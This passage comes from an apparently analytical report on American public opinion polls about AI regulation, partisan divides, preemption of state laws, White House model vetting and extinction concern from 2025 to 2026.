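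The policies in TechNet's poll mostly involved cooperation between companies and government. Support was 62% for working together on "responsible AI development", 62% for companies helping government workers learn to use AI, and 60% for companies helping to test AI tools that federal employees would use. These policies are easy to support, and none would require companies to do anything, unlike the order's reporting requirement.

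The poll included one restriction on companies, a ban on exporting AI products to hostile foreign countries, which 62% supported. About as many supported the cooperative measures, so the poll gives little reason to think that the public preferred voluntary arrangements to binding rules.

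## Opinion after the order was revoked, 2025 to 2026

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Developers of the largest models no longer had to report their training plans and red-team results to the Commerce Department. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which placed no requirements on AI companies and made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

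Pollsters later asked about two more federal measures. The first was preemption, which stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a preemption measure from a budget bill, but in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The second was a White House plan from May 2026 to vet new AI models for safety.

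### The parties in March 2025

YouGov surveyed 1,132 adult citizens from 5 to 7 March 2025, about six weeks after the revocation. The published results include no question about the revocation. When asked about AI regulation in general, 71% wanted more, compared with 68% after the election. The difference is small enough to be chance.

| | Much more | Somewhat more | More (total) | No change | Less (total) | Not sure |
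|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 30% | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Democrats | 50% | 33% | 83% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Independents | 38% | 27% | 65% | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Republicans | 36% | 30% | 66% | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Harris voters | 52% | 32% | 84% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Trump voters | 36% | 34% | 70% | 12% | 4% | 14% |

With about 390 Democrats and 310 Republicans in the sample, the 17-point party gap on regulation is well above the 10-point threshold for chance. On extinction, 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were concerned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Republicans were more likely to be "not at all concerned" (29%, compared with 16% of Democrats).

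These crosstabs also help explain September's 24-point party gap in wanting AI "much more" regulated. The list of industries probably didn't cause all of it, because Democrats were still 14 points ahead in March 2025, when YouGov asked about AI on its own again. A year earlier, Republicans had been 4 points ahead on the same standalone question. Chance alone would rarely produce a swing of more than about 14 points, and this one was 18, so the parties probably did move apart between March 2024 and March 2025. The list may still have exaggerated the September gap, because the Democratic figure was 40% in March 2024, 61% in September and 50% in March 2025.

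### Which worries divide the parties

YouGov also asked how concerned people were about 15 possible results of AI. The gaps in the share "very concerned" varied a great deal:

| Very concerned about | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of political propaganda | 70% | 43% | 27 |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 54% | 36% | 18 |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 54% | 36% | 18 |
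| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 40% | 17 |
| More powerful surveillance states | 54% | 39% | 15 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| Diminished human creativity and drive | 49% | 44% | 5 |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Dependency on technology | 49% | 47% | 2 |

On the other six, including deepfakes, privacy and crime, Democrats led by 12 to 14 points. Eleven of the 15 gaps are therefore too large to be explained by chance, which would normally produce about one such gap.

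Democrats were more worried than Republicans about what powerful people might do with AI, but the parties largely agreed about its effects on work and daily life. One possible reason is that Trump had just taken office and Elon Musk, who owned both an AI company and a social media platform, was working in his administration. Democrats asked about propaganda or the power of technology companies may have had Musk in mind. Without answers to the same 15 questions from before the election, it is hard to tell how much of the divide was new.

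### The trend to spring 2026

YouGov repeated some or all of its three main questions in *AI Uses* (2025), an April survey of 1,100 adult citizens, and again that June. It asked again about AI's effects on society in *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and about all three main questions in *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens.

| Survey | More regulation | Of which "much more" | Negative effects on society | Extinction concern |
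|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 68% | 34% | 34% | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 71% | 41% | 40% | 37% |
| 23–25 April 2025 | 73% | 38% | 41% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | – | – | 47% | 43% |
| 8–10 January 2026 | – | – | 49% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 75% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

All four measures rose between the first survey and the last by more than chance would explain. But the first survey, taken after the election, may have had an unusually AI-friendly sample, which would exaggerate the rises. The share of workers who feared losing work to AI supports this possibility. It was 28% in that survey, then returned to its earlier level, with 34% in April 2025, 35% in June and 36% in spring 2026, though part of that rise may come from wording. Measured from March 2025 instead, total support for more regulation rose only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The other three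 measures still rose by more than chance would explain.

The pessimism also grew among people who use AI. Among those who used AI tools at least weekly, the share who expected AI to harm society rose from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June, according to YouGov, although 51% still expected a positive effect. Weekly use rose from 28% of Americans in March 2025 to 37% in spring 2026. Since weekly users are much more positive than everyone else, that growth should have made the public friendlier to AI if nothing else had changed.

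The answer options affect how lopsided opinion looks. When YouGov (2026) let people choose "equally positive and negative" in a poll for *The Economist* from 6 to 9 March, 47% expected negative effects on society and 16% expected positive effects. Three weeks later, on YouGov's usual scale, the figures were 46% and 31%. A middle option labelled as a mixture seems to attract mild optimists but few pessimists.

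Extinction concern was back at almost exactly its April 2023 level of 46%. Among adults under 30, the share concerned kept falling, from 38% in March 2024 to 27% in March 2025, then rose to 43% in spring 2026. Swings that wide are hard to trust. Among people aged 65 and over, concern rose gradually throughout, from 30% in April 2023 to 44% in spring 2026, so older Americans may never have become less worried.

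The question's position in the survey could explain some of the latest figure. In spring 2026 it came last, after questions about AI encouraging self-harm and military AI deciding to use deadly force. In March 2025 it followed less grim questions about specific worries and lost jobs. Around that time, 41% also told YouGov they were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race, slightly fewer than for AI alone. As with the 2023 general question about humanity's end, respondents were no more concerned about the broader possibility than about the specific one it includes.

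### Republicans catch up

The growth in support for regulation after March 2025 was mostly among Republicans:

| | Democrats, March 2025 | Democrats, spring 2026 | Republicans, March 2025 | Republicans, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | 83% | 83% | 66% | 77% |
| "Much more" regulation | 50% | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Negative effects on society | 41% | 51% | 39% | 41% |
| Extinction concern | 38% | 52% | 35% | 48% |

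The party gap on regulation shrank from 17 points to 6, a change that could be due to chance. Concern about AI causing human extinction rose among both Democrats and Republicans by more than chance would explain, but stayed at 38% among independents.

The revocation does not seem to explain the rise in support for regulation well. It reduced the amount of regulation in force, so someone who wanted the same rules as before might now answer "more", but only if they had noticed the change. Support had barely moved six weeks after the revocation. The larger change came in the following year and among Republicans, who had the least reason to want a Biden policy back.

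Expectations about society followed a different pattern. In March 2024, under Biden, Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats by 18 points. In every survey after Trump took office, Democrats were more pessimistic. The gap was 2 points in March 2025, 10 in April (43% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans), 3 in January 2026 (48% and 45%) and 10 in spring 2026. The 10-point gaps are of borderline statistical significance, but the disappearance of the 18-point Republican lead in pessimism is a clear change.

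### A check from random samples

Pew's randomly recruited panel showed a similar shift. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported the results in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, based on a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Among Republicans, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, down 9 points since 2023. Among Democrats, the figure was 51%, up from 46% in 2023 and 31% in 2021. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it and YouGov does not, so the two pollsters found similar shifts using different definitions of a partisan.

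The two parties differed more over whom to trust to regulate AI. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54% compared with a third of Republicans. Democrats' distrust of US regulation gives them a reason to want stricter rules in general while doubting any that the Trump administration might write.

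Neither Pew survey measured whether people wanted more regulation. The closest random-sample evidence on that question comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reported that majorities across party lines told Annenberg the government had not done enough to regulate AI. This supports the direction of YouGov's finding but not the exact percentages.

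### Blocking state laws

Americans generally supported regulation but were divided on preemption. In YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), a one-question poll of 14,928 adults on 26 November, opinion appears to have been almost evenly split, with 34% in support, 36% opposed and 30% unsure. When YouGov repeated the question in spring 2026, 31% supported blocking state laws and 40% opposed it. The share who were unsure remained at 30%, even though Trump had issued his order between the two polls.

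The parties were much further apart on this than on regulation itself:

| Spring 2026 | Support blocking state laws | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 21% | 50% | 30% |
| Independents | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| Republicans | 43% | 28% | 28% |

Since 77% of Republicans wanted AI more regulated and 43% supported preemption, at least 20% held both views. Those views are consistent if they wanted one set of federal rules to replace fifty sets of state rules, but less so if they expected no federal rules at all. YouGov's question did not specify what would replace the state laws. Support would probably differ between a question that paired preemption with a strict federal law and one that offered no replacement.

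The 22-point gap in support may reflect views of Trump more than views of federalism. In 2026, "the federal government" meant his administration, which Republicans trusted more to regulate AI. Respondents might have answered differently under a Democratic president.

### Vetting new models

The highest support for a specific federal measure came in a poll of 1,000 people that the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank focused on marriage and family life, conducted with YouGov on 7 May 2026. In the poll, 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety, 4% were opposed and 14% were neutral. Support was higher among Trump voters (90%) than among Harris voters (79%). Mitchell (2026) reported the results in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

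Mitchell gives the results without the exact question, and the policy was unsettled. The New York Times had reported that the draft order would require vetting of all frontier models (the most advanced ones) before release. Mitchell's sources said it would cover only companies seeking government contracts, and that officials were considering making even this optional. The 82% therefore shows support for the idea of safety vetting, but not which version people wanted or whether they would accept delays to useful products to get it.

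The poll also found that 87% supported vetting for the wellbeing of children and families, a result that reflects the sponsor's interests. Few people would object to that aim. About as many, 88%, supported vetting for national security.

In July 2024, 43% of Republicans told AIPI they wanted to repeal Biden's order. Two years later, almost every Trump voter in this poll supported government safety checks when Trump's White House was to carry them out, although mandatory vetting before release would go further than Biden's order. The agency likely to do the vetting was also the same one, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The polls differ in wording and sponsor, so they can't isolate the effect of Trump's name, but they fit the idea that some Republican opposition to the order was opposition to Biden.

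### Autumn 2026

By autumn the parties seemed to agree less than they had in spring. In an *Economist* poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be due to chance. But these figures cover only the most worried people, and Democrats had already been more likely to choose the strongest answers in March 2025.

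Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support for more regulation in October, up 6 points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majority support in both parties, at 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. That 13-point gap is closer to the one YouGov found in March 2025 than to the 6-point gap in spring 2026, so the parties may not have converged as much as the spring survey suggested.

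Poll results were closer on the pace of AI development. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reported that 65% of respondents in late May and early June said AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October. The results were similar even though YouGov used an opt-in sample and NORC recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses.

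The polls differed widely on extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, compared with YouGov's 45% in spring. Worry may have grown over the summer, but Quinnipiac's question was also easier to agree with, because a person can be concerned that AI might threaten human survival without being concerned that it "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", as YouGov put it.
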